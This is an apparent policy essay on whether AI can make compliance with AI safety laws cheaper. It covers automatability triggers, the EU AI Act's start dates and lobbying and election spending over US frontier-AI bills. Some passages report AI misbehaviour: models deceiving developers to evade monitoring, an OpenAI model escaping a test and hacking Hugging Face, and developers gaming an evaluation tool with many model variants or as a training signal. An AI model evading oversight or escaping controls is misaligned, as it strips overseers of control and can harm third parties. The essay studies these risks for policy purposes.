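Rinehart's exercise is a small test of AI on a compliance task, and the chatbots made mistakes that a careful analyst would catch. Grok estimated the hours for two AI systems when the question was about one. It also used an average hourly wage that did not match the wages it had listed for four kinds of staff. The FDA had a similar experience with Elsa, described earlier, which saved a lot of time on some tasks but also made obvious errors.

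Marino and Lane describe how automated compliance would have to work. One program, the "Inspector", checks an AI system against the law, and another, the "Mechanic", repairs any violations the Inspector finds. The Inspector's worst error is to pass a system that breaks the law, since nobody then repairs it. Flagging a lawful system is less serious but leads to needless repairs. The Inspector also needs complete and current information, which is hard to assemble when a system contains models and data from many suppliers.

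Suppose an Inspector checks 1,000 parts of a system, 50 of which break a rule, and misjudges 2% of them. It catches 49 of the 50 violations and also flags 19 of the 950 lawful parts. A person then has to check 68 parts instead of 1,000. If each human check takes an hour and costs $100, the company saves $93,200 on those checks.

The AI has also missed one violation. If that violation could bring a fine of $1 million, as a first violation can in New York, the saving is worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is below about 9%. A human checker would miss some violations too, so a company should compare the AI with its own staff. When a violation is likely to be discovered, a company has reason to keep people checking, even if AI is much cheaper.

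### Cheaper compliance could lead to longer rules

If following a rule costs almost nothing, legislators have less reason to keep it short. Ohm himself fears this could lead to laws so complex that only machines can follow them, which would leave room for fraud and for companies that exploit loopholes.

Longer rules could use up all the savings. In the example above, automation leaves 20.8% of the original cost. If legislators then write 4.8 times as many requirements of the same kind, the total cost returns to its original level. People would also do almost as much compliance work as before, because every new requirement adds some work that AI cannot do.

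New York's law could let requirements grow without a new vote. The office that enforces it may consider additional reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Each addition could look reasonable when AI can fill in the form.

Ohm replies that cost is only one reason to reject a rule. Legislators can still ask whether it addresses a real problem and whether people can understand it, and he expects many proposals to fail on those grounds. Recent history gives his view some support. While AI tools were improving rapidly, New York adopted most of California's text instead of adding a second set of duties, and California dropped compulsory audits. But both states were responding to political pressure over the cost of regulation, and if that cost falls, the pressure may weaken.

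### Cheap reports can be empty

Writing a detailed safety report used to take weeks, so a long report was some evidence that people had studied the model. An AI system can now produce a convincing one in minutes, whether or not anybody ran the tests. Readers who cannot tell which reports describe real tests will learn less from all of them, including those that do.

In a documented case of faked automated compliance, US regulators banned truck logging devices in November 2026. The makers had certified the devices, and some then helped carriers falsify the records.

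AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models with their own tools. If one AI model checks another from the same company, the two may also have the same blind spots. Both state laws require developers to report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe.

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York can fine a large developer that makes one. However, the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company whose AI tool invented a test result could argue that it had reasonably trusted the tool. That defence would be weaker if regulators expected companies to check such tools before relying on them.

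People faked reports long before AI, and automation can also make faking harder. A machine can record every test as it happens, and an outsider can run the same test again. Some of the falsified truck logs showed trucks travelling at 130 miles an hour, which anyone could see was impossible. Readers can check a safety report in a similar way if it includes the test questions and raw results, but not if it gives only conclusions.

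Checking is harder when the company cannot share the model or its data. Marino and Lane describe verifying such information without direct access to it as an unsolved problem. A company could instead give outsiders access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Because these evaluators must be paid, a law requiring such checks would cost more than the chatbots estimated, however cheap the reports themselves become.

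## Should a rule wait until compliance is cheap?

California's and New York's AI laws start on fixed dates, even though AI may later do much of the work they require for far less money. A legislature that expects the cost to fall could pass a rule now that starts only once it has fallen, using a clause that O'Keefe and Frazier call an automatability trigger. Some laws already have clauses that make them wait for an event, which lawyers call sunrise clauses. For example, some American states will not license a new occupation until a study has shown a need for it (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier 2026, *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare).

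### How the trigger would work

O'Keefe and Frazier attach their sample trigger to an imaginary bill that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain AI models without permission. The bill covers a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and if, compared with using only the internet, the model would raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost by 50%. Experts now judge the second condition largely by hand. On the podcast O'Keefe put the cost of one such evaluation at $1 million, but stressed that the number was made up.

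The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system existed that

- can tell whether the bill covers a model;
- wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the bill does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does;
- is available to every regulated firm on fair and equal terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

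All of these figures are placeholders. O'Keefe and Frazier also leave open whether firms would have to use the tool and whether small firms should get a subsidy for it.

Suppose developers train 200 models a year that pass the spending test, and 2 of them are truly dangerous. Testing all of them costs $2 million with the tool and $200 million by hand. A tool that only just meets the standard catches 1.98 of the 2 dangerous models on average. It also flags 1% of the 198 harmless ones, which is another 1.98, so half of its flags are false. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

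*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous models the tool misses and *f* the share of harmless models it flags. If a tenth of the models were dangerous, 92% of the flags would be correct. If only one in a thousand were, 9% would be.

Experts would then examine about four flagged models by hand, for about $4 million. The total of $6 million is still 3% of the cost of doing everything by hand. But a developer whose harmless model is falsely flagged pays $1 million and has to wait, although the cost under the clause appears to be $10,000.

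### The case for waiting

In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who usually favour more and less AI regulation respectively, offer the trigger as a bargain between the two camps. The side that wants rules agrees to wait, and the other side commits to accepting them once AI has improved. A trigger already in the statute book is more credible than a promise to regulate "someday", because legislatures usually do nothing.

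The trigger also caps the cost of compliance for every firm. A coverage threshold of 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue exempts small firms, but it does not limit what a covered firm must spend. With the trigger, software companies also know that they will have customers if they build a cheap enough tool.

Finally, the trigger adjusts to the speed of AI progress, unlike a fixed date. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous. They limit this claim to risks that grow with a model's general ability. A specialised biology model could be dangerous long before any AI could evaluate it reliably.

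### When the danger arrives before the tool

Suppose that the tool is three years away. Evaluating 200 models a year by hand would cost $600 million in that time, so waiting saves $600 million. But suppose that models become dangerous a year before the tool is ready. If the rule would have prevented a disaster costing *D* with probability *x* during that year, waiting was a mistake when

*x* × *D* > $600 million

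Waiting is a mistake if the rule would have reduced the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by at least 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. For a $10 billion accident, the reduction would have to be at least 6 percentage points. The trigger therefore works much better for rules against moderate harms than for rules against catastrophes.

O'Keefe accepts most of this. He told Rozenshtein that the trigger makes the most sense where a catastrophe is unlikely before the tool exists, and that society should be willing to spend a lot to prevent the next pandemic. By that reasoning, a bill about engineered pathogens is one of the worst places for a trigger.

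### Can anyone show that the tool works?

The Secretary of Commerce would need evidence that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. If a tool's true miss rate is 1%, the chance that it catches all of *n* dangerous models in a trial is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. For the usual 95% confidence, the tool would therefore have to catch all of about 300 dangerous models. In the example above, only two appear each year, so someone would have to build the rest on purpose or use harmless stand-ins that may not resemble real dangerous models.

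An official who dislikes the rule could therefore truthfully say that nobody had shown the tool to be good enough. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that it is also hard to measure how much a tool would save firms in practice.

They mention in a footnote that a malicious developer could use a certified tool as a training signal, rewarding a model each time the tool rated it more capable of engineering pathogens. At $10,000 a run, a thousand runs would cost $10 million. A lower price would save honest firms money, but it would also make this misuse cheaper.

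Developers could also game the test. A developer with a dangerous model could submit 100 slightly different versions of it, at a total cost of $1 million. If the tool's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 63%. Rozenshtein raised the general worry that firms would aim at the measure instead of at safety. Frazier answered that they would have no reason to, because the tool merely does their paperwork and earns them no reward. That may be true of a transparency report, but under the sample bill a pass allows the developer to release the model. O'Keefe was more cautious than Frazier and called such problems endemic to setting measures.

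### Who wants the tool certified?

When a rule has a trigger, the fight over it continues after the legislature votes, much as insurers and carmakers kept fighting over which belt laws counted towards the 1984 escape clause. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their sample forces the secretary to make a finding, and that a strongly deregulatory administration could delay one for a long time. O'Keefe also thought that companies might challenge a finding in court.

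The firms with the most at stake would not want a finding. A developer that would lose $50 million if it could not release a model has reason to spend up to that amount to prevent certification. The toolmaker would take in only $2 million a year from 200 evaluations at $10,000 each. Small developers would benefit from the price cap once the rule applied, but until then they pay nothing, so they have no reason to hurry.

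A trigger also removes one reason for large developers to support the rule, because a $10,000 evaluation burdens smaller competitors far less than a $1 million one. Developers that keep their weights secret and compete with firms that give theirs away are the most likely to want early certification, since the sample bill would restrict only their competitors' business model. Safety campaigners would also want early certification.

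#### New Jersey's smart-gun law

New Jersey tried something similar with handguns. A 2002 law required every handgun sold in the state to be one that fires only for its authorised user, within 30 months of such a gun becoming available anywhere in the United States. Its sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, hoped to encourage manufacturers to develop these guns.

The law had the opposite effect, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). A shop in California and another in Maryland said they would stock the Armatix iP1, a pistol that works only near a special watch. Angry gun owners bombarded both shops with calls, the Maryland shop's co-owner received death threats, and both shops dropped their plans. Weinberg offered to repeal the mandate if the National Rifle Association (NRA) promised not to obstruct the technology, but she got no answer.

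The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued in May 2014 to make the state's attorney general declare that the iP1 met the legal definition, according to *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA. That November the acting attorney general found that it did not, because anybody could fire the gun while the watch was within range (NRA-ILA, 2023). In 2019 the state replaced most of the law. A commission now sets standards and lists approved guns, and a listing creates a duty for dealers (Giffords, *Smart Guns in New Jersey*).

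The comparison with AI is imperfect. Gun buyers stood to lose access to all ordinary handguns, whereas most AI developers would only have to pay for a test, and it is easier to frighten two shops than to stop a whole software industry. Rozenshtein asked why Silicon Valley companies would build a tool that would subject them to regulation. O'Keefe replied that antitrust law probably forbids companies to agree not to build it, and that outsiders could build it on openly available models. His reply is more convincing about whether the tool would be built than about whether it would be certified. Still, New Jersey's experience suggests that a trigger does not always encourage the technology it depends on.

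### Setting a deadline instead

Regulators sometimes set a deadline before the technology to meet it exists. Rozenshtein's example was car emissions, where California and the federal government told manufacturers how far to cut and let them work out how. OSHA also set its 1974 limit on vinyl chloride before there was a cheap way to meet it. If it had waited, plastics makers would have had less reason to develop one.

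Frazier suggested a compromise on the podcast. The rule would start when the tool exists or after a fixed period, such as 18 months or three years, whichever comes first. The deadline gives developers good reason to help build the tool. If they know that 200 evaluations a year will soon cost them $1 million each, a tool that cuts the cost to $10,000 each will save them $198 million a year. They would still prefer the official finding that the tool exists to come as late as possible.

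The European Union came close to adopting this compromise. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to link the start to the availability of standards or other support. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that the Commission would first have had to decide formally that this support was adequate. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to AI in certain regulated products 12 months after it, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

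Unlike O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger, the proposal set no maximum price and did not depend on AI doing the work. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, records who wanted what:

| Group | Preferred start |
|---|---|
| SME United (small businesses) | Once standards and official guidance exist |
| European Economic and Social Committee (an EU advisory body) | Linked to the availability of standards |
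| Connect Europe and GSMA (telecoms companies) | One year after the standards are in place |
| CCIA Europe (members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU governments and the Parliament's committees | The same fixed dates |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, uses the fixed dates and contains no condition. Parliament had backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 to give companies predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company cannot easily plan for a rule that might begin six months after an announcement, and under O'Keefe and Frazier's sample, it would have one month.

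The fixed dates are the same as the proposed backstops. Under the Commission's plan, the rules could have started earlier than those dates but not later, so a company that only wanted delay had nothing to gain from keeping the condition. Small businesses had more to gain from tying the start date to guidance, because they have fewer lawyers to help them comply without it. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay itself. A weakness of deadlines is that they can be moved, as the EU did with an earlier one when the standards were not ready.

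No legislature appears to have adopted a true automatability trigger. O'Keefe himself advised against copying the sample clause into a bill before someone has worked out how it would operate.

### Legal protection for firms that use approved tools

If officials can identify a reliable compliance tool, the law could also be more lenient with firms that use it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several degrees of protection. Regulators might inspect these firms less often, or presume that they had complied unless evidence showed otherwise. A stronger version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

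Complete protection from liability for developers whose models pass would weaken their reason to look for what the tool missed. In the example with 200 models, a model that passes still has about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm, the expected harm is about $2 million, so an expert evaluation that cost $1 million and caught the mistake would be worth buying. A developer that would have to compensate the victims has reason to buy it, but one with complete protection does not. Lighter inspection or a rebuttable presumption leaves more of that incentive in place.

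O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to firms that mislead or manipulate the tool, and would want several competing vendors before regulators approved any. The falsified truck logs are a reason to check the vendors as well. Firms that had bought an approved tool would also have reason to defend it even after better tools appeared, because they would lose their legal protection if regulators withdrew approval.

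O'Keefe and Frazier compare their idea to the AI Act's codes of practice, but European law is more cautious. According to the July 2026 regulation, these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

### Paying for the tools

The sample trigger's price cap may leave toolmakers with too little to earn. A tool that costs $20 million to build and brings in $2 million a year takes ten years to earn back that money, even if it costs nothing to run. OSHA's rule on power presses had a similar problem with certifiers.

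Governments or charities could fill the gap. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest paying for data sets and computing, building demonstration tools for existing laws, and giving toolmakers early access to AI models that are not yet public. They also suggest advance market commitments, which are promises, made before a product exists, to pay for it once it does. If a government promised to add $90,000 to the $10,000 price of each of the first 200 evaluations, it would spend $18 million and the toolmaker would recover its $20 million in the first year.

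Such spending does not depend on a trigger. Under a rule with a fixed date, or one already in force, a cheaper tool saves firms money from the day it arrives, and the public is protected whether or not anyone has certified the tool. But money alone may not produce the tool quickly. Marino and Lane, who think automated compliance is inevitable, wrote in January 2026 that researchers had yet to specify exactly how it should work.

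## Who supports and who opposes AI safety rules, and is cost the reason?

A rule that takes effect when compliance becomes cheap is a good compromise only if its opponents object to the cost. Cost explains surprisingly little about who supports or opposes the American laws on frontier AI. Investors in start-ups have given tens of millions of dollars to fight laws that exempt almost every start-up. Anthropic and OpenAI were on opposite sides for nearly two years, though they would pay about the same to comply.

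### The fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. An early version would have required developers to certify their models' safety to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, then concluded that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

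Some opponents, such as the policy writer Dean Ball, worried less about the paperwork than about who would use the new regulatory office. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagined parents teaching their children with AI instead of sending them to public schools. Teachers' unions would complain to politicians, who would pressure the one agency with power over the models. If catastrophes turned out to be rare, the agency's staff would have time to spare and a budget to defend, so they might start finding safety problems in the models used for teaching. Ball expected doctors and lawyers to act as the teachers' unions would.

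This forecast is about an office that was never created, and Ball conceded that its only formal power would have been to receive documents. But the flight engineers' dispute shows that workers do use safety rules to protect jobs, sometimes while sincerely believing the rules are needed for safety.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, required much less, mainly that large developers publish their own safety plans and follow them. Anthropic supported it and OpenAI did not. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote an open letter urging Newsom not to allow any AI law that could drive start-ups out of California, according to 김 (2026), *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*. Hardly any start-ups would have met the bill's thresholds for coverage.

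That same month, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (pre-emption). Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress.

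### How OpenAI changed sides

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed protecting companies from liability and from state rules on frontier safety if they voluntarily let a federal body review their models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The White House later prepared an executive order against state AI laws, but OpenAI had already told the government that pre-empting them would need an act of Congress, according to National Law Review.

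Congress did not act, so OpenAI turned to the states. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois and called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws would become the basis for a national one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes this as a backup plan to get laws the industry could accept. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, which requires outside audits on top of the duties in the California and New York laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said he was pleasantly surprised.

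In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its own models had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wanted developers to watch for models that get around security controls during training or testing and leak other people's confidential information. It said this would help developers catch problems early and share what they learned.

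The following month OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to set standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). It also asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

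The hack explains the timing of the August request, but OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed in June that a federal framework build on the state laws. OpenAI's policy agenda still supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once Congress passes a comprehensive framework. In 2025 the company offered voluntary reviews in return for pre-emption, and by September 2026 it was offering compulsory tests and audits.

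### Why investors fight laws that exempt start-ups

Cost does not seem to decide these positions, because start-ups below the thresholds also care about the laws. Leading the Future's donors include Perplexity, an AI search company that has probably never trained a model large enough to fall under them, and several venture capitalists (NOTUS (2026)). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

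Paperwork costs can't explain gifts of that size. The highest estimate for the original RAISE Act, described earlier, was about $700,000 a year per developer. The two men's $50 million would cover one developer's costs for about 70 years.

A law that made developers wait before releasing a model could cost investors far more. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the AI companies in its portfolio, and such a law would cut their total value by $20 billion. The fund would lose $1 billion, so a $50 million donation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. California and New York do not make developers wait, but an investor may reasonably expect later laws to do so. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes some of Leading the Future's donors as OpenAI's president and its investors, so these donors also own part of a company that the current laws cover.

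Small firms may also doubt that their exemption will last. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold will eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue test, like the one in the state laws, delays this only while a firm stays small, and investors fund start-ups in the hope that they will grow.

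Developers that publish their models' weights have another objection, which cheaper compliance would not remove. Ball notes that they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee the safeguards, because anyone with the weights can strip the safeguards out. If a law requires monitoring or guaranteed safeguards, these developers have to stop publishing weights, however good their compliance software is. Meta, which published the weights of its main models at the time, argued that SB 1047 would endanger open models.

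In Europe, cost explains the positions much better. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to many ordinary companies, including small ones. Business groups asked for later start dates, while consumer and civil society groups, which would not pay, objected to the delay. Compliance costs seem to influence companies' positions more when they are a noticeable share of what the companies earn.

### Why large developers disagreed with each other

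The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that large developers will support rules with high fixed costs. Anthropic and OpenAI are both large and do similar work, so SB 1047 and SB 53 should have helped or hurt them about equally, yet they disagreed about both bills.

Anthropic has asked for rules that could cost it far more than transparency reports do. In announcing a donation to a campaign group, Anthropic (2026) says it supported the state transparency laws but now thinks transparency is not enough. It wants governments to require independent evaluation of developers, check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. If a government held back Anthropic's best model for three months, the company would lose three months of sales from it.

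This is evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger, and its support began before there was much public pressure. But a company would also ask for a power to block releases if it expected its own models to pass the tests and its competitors' models to fail more often. A harder test of Anthropic's support will come if a government uses such a power against one of its models.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

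R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It says intense competition gives these developers reason to want rules that burden smaller firms and keep new ones out. As evidence of that competition, it notes that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. The developers also know more about their models than legislators do, so they can steer the details of a law. R Street accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but argues that the effect on competition is the same.

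The usual reply is that the laws exempt small firms. The condition for gaining from a rule, set out earlier, shows how much this matters. Suppose tests and audits cost every covered developer $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could cover that by raising prices 0.1%, while one with $600 million would need to raise them about 1.7%. If prices rose by 1.7%, the large developer would gain about $160 million a year after paying for its tests and audits.

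Prices will not rise like that if customers can switch to exempt start-ups or to foreign developers outside the law. Both covered firms then lose $10 million. Whether the accusation is right therefore depends on how good the exempt models are. If only a few companies can build what customers need, those companies could raise prices under a costly rule. If ten others are close behind, as R Street says, the leading companies probably could not, unless the rule covers most of the ten. R Street's evidence of competition shows why incumbents might want protection, but it also suggests that a law with exemptions would give them little protection.

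Anthropic's proposal to lower the computing threshold for large developers also fits badly with the charge, because Anthropic expects the change to affect itself more than most competitors. Some of its other requests fit the charge better. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Both would hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic gives national security as the reason, but even if that reason is sound, the measures would also help it commercially.

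A rule can also protect incumbents in ways unrelated to prices. A developer that has already built a safety team and an audit routine for California can meet a similar law elsewhere at little extra cost. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue next year has to build both from scratch, although it can outsource much of the work. The incumbent's advantage is small compared with the cost of training the models.

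### Liability, conflicting laws and fear of something stricter

In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit when people can sue AI developers over disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

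A bill like this gives developers a financial reason to accept a reporting duty. If the reports cost $1 million a year and a disaster would otherwise cost the developer $1 billion in damages, the liability protection is worth the price once the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year. OpenAI already publishes such reports, so it would get the protection for almost nothing. Liability protection therefore explains OpenAI's support for this bill, but not its later support for compulsory audits.

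Companies also object to laws that differ from state to state. But separate filings in all 50 states, at $700,000 each, would cost $35 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Contradictory requirements would be a bigger problem, because a developer could not sell the same model in two states if one required a safeguard that the other prohibited. OpenAI has praised states that copy each other's laws, which suggests that it cares more about uniform rules than lenient ones. New York had already removed much of the conflict between its law and California's by adopting most of California's text.

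R Street thinks that some companies support mild rules because they expect harsher ones otherwise. It mentions federal proposals to let the government seize the assets of companies that seem to be building superintelligence, and to pause the construction of data centres. A reader of Ball's essay made the same argument against him, writing that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will panic and pass a broader law than a minimal one passed now.

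Such a motive is hard to prove, because a company that acts on it will say it simply believes in safety. It fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's proposals became stricter as the states acted, the public mood worsened and its own models caused an incident. All of this happened within a few months, so nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

### Who gives regulators their information?

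R Street's charge is partly based on the idea that officials depend on the industry for facts. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, kept 2,664 that were long enough to analyse, and used language models to extract and classify the sources each cited.

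Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter, but they cited fewer sources than every other type except individuals. The results imply that a comment of typical length would cite about 4 sources if a business wrote it, 7 if a trade association did, 9 if a civil society group did and 10 if a university did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference.

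Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies submit informal comments and their associations make the legal case.

The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It did not measure lobbying, congressional testimony or private meetings, where the researchers say industry has an enormous advantage. Counting citations also misses facts that only companies know, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing. A single such fact could influence an official without being cited.

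### The money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The two main networks each have separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future's largest known donors are Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The network said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Federal filings for the super PACs showed $50.8 million (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026)). Affiliated nonprofits and promised gifts may account for some of the difference. The Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, but Greg Brockman reportedly backed out of the rest after intense criticism (Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial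 AI Super PAC* (2026)). He called the matter a distraction.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, half of it after that announcement, on condition that none of the money is used to influence elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

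The condition limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that nonprofits of this type generally have to spend less than half their money on election work. If other donors gave $40 million, the nonprofit could spend almost $20 million on elections. If Anthropic added $40 million for public education, the limit would rise to almost $40 million, so nearly all of the other donors' money could go to campaigns.

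Meta has its own political committees. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two that held a total of $65 million and had spent none of it. It also lists $1.9 million in spending, and Meta committees active in Texas and Illinois.

The table shows five of the races in which these groups spent money. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. You Can Push Back is a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire.

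| Race | Who spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Rutinel won |
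| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |

More than a quarter of all the AI money went to the Bores race. A campaign against one legislator makes more sense as a warning to others than as a way to avoid the cost of the RAISE Act, which was already law. Sledge describes the model, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A committee collects a huge fund, punishes a few opponents and rewards friends in both parties. The warning was weak here because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

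After the primary, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Committees that back candidates who are likely to win can also claim high success rates. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races, then advertised a success rate of about 92% (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

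The results are weak evidence about AI policy, because Democrats won control of Congress that year and most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First nonetheless called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Conservatives are also split. Public First has a committee for Republicans who favour safeguards. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, left-wing members of Congress, would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). The group spent about $2 million on Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and its candidates lost all four. Leading the Future has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where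 AI regulation is in dispute (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

### Why public worry does not organise itself

R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Such widespread worry gives politicians a reason to compete to regulate AI. But as Olson's theory of groups would predict, worry alone does not produce a campaign, because people who fear an AI catastrophe can leave the work to others.

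Data centres, by contrast, went directly to voters, who rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms, Stan reports. People who live near a data centre know that it affects them and what they stand to lose. They could also vote against one with no extra effort while at the polls, much as people in 1974 needed only a stamp to complain about the ignition interlock. The risks of a poorly tested model don't fall on a particular neighbourhood, and no ballot measure let voters decide whether developers should test models before release. Voters who wanted such testing had to choose between candidates who also differed on other issues.

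Legislators can learn from the result that AI is unpopular, but not which rules people want. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in politics, told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and about AI systems that might take people's jobs or "maybe kill us all". A developer can respond to anger about a data centre by building it somewhere else, and a safety framework doesn't help someone who has lost a job.

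The campaign for AI safety rules has large donors, but one of the biggest, Anthropic, is an AI developer. Anthropic has provided about two-fifths of Public First Action's money, taking the total as the $80 million the group had reported plus Anthropic's July gift. The group is therefore a well-funded advocate for the public interest, but it depends heavily on a company the rules would cover. If Anthropic's interests changed, the group would have to replace that money from people with much less at stake.

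Many individuals write to regulators about AI. Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments because they were too short to contain much evidence, and individuals had written about 80% of them. Among the longer comments, individuals cited the fewest sources of any group, about two or three per comment.

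## Who would earn money from automated compliance with AI rules?

Developers, investors and campaign donors have money at stake in AI rules, and so do others whom firms pay for compliance, such as employees, software companies, auditors and lawyers. Anyone who earns income from compliance with a rule has a reason to want it kept, and automation changes who earns that income.

### Software companies, consultants and lawyers

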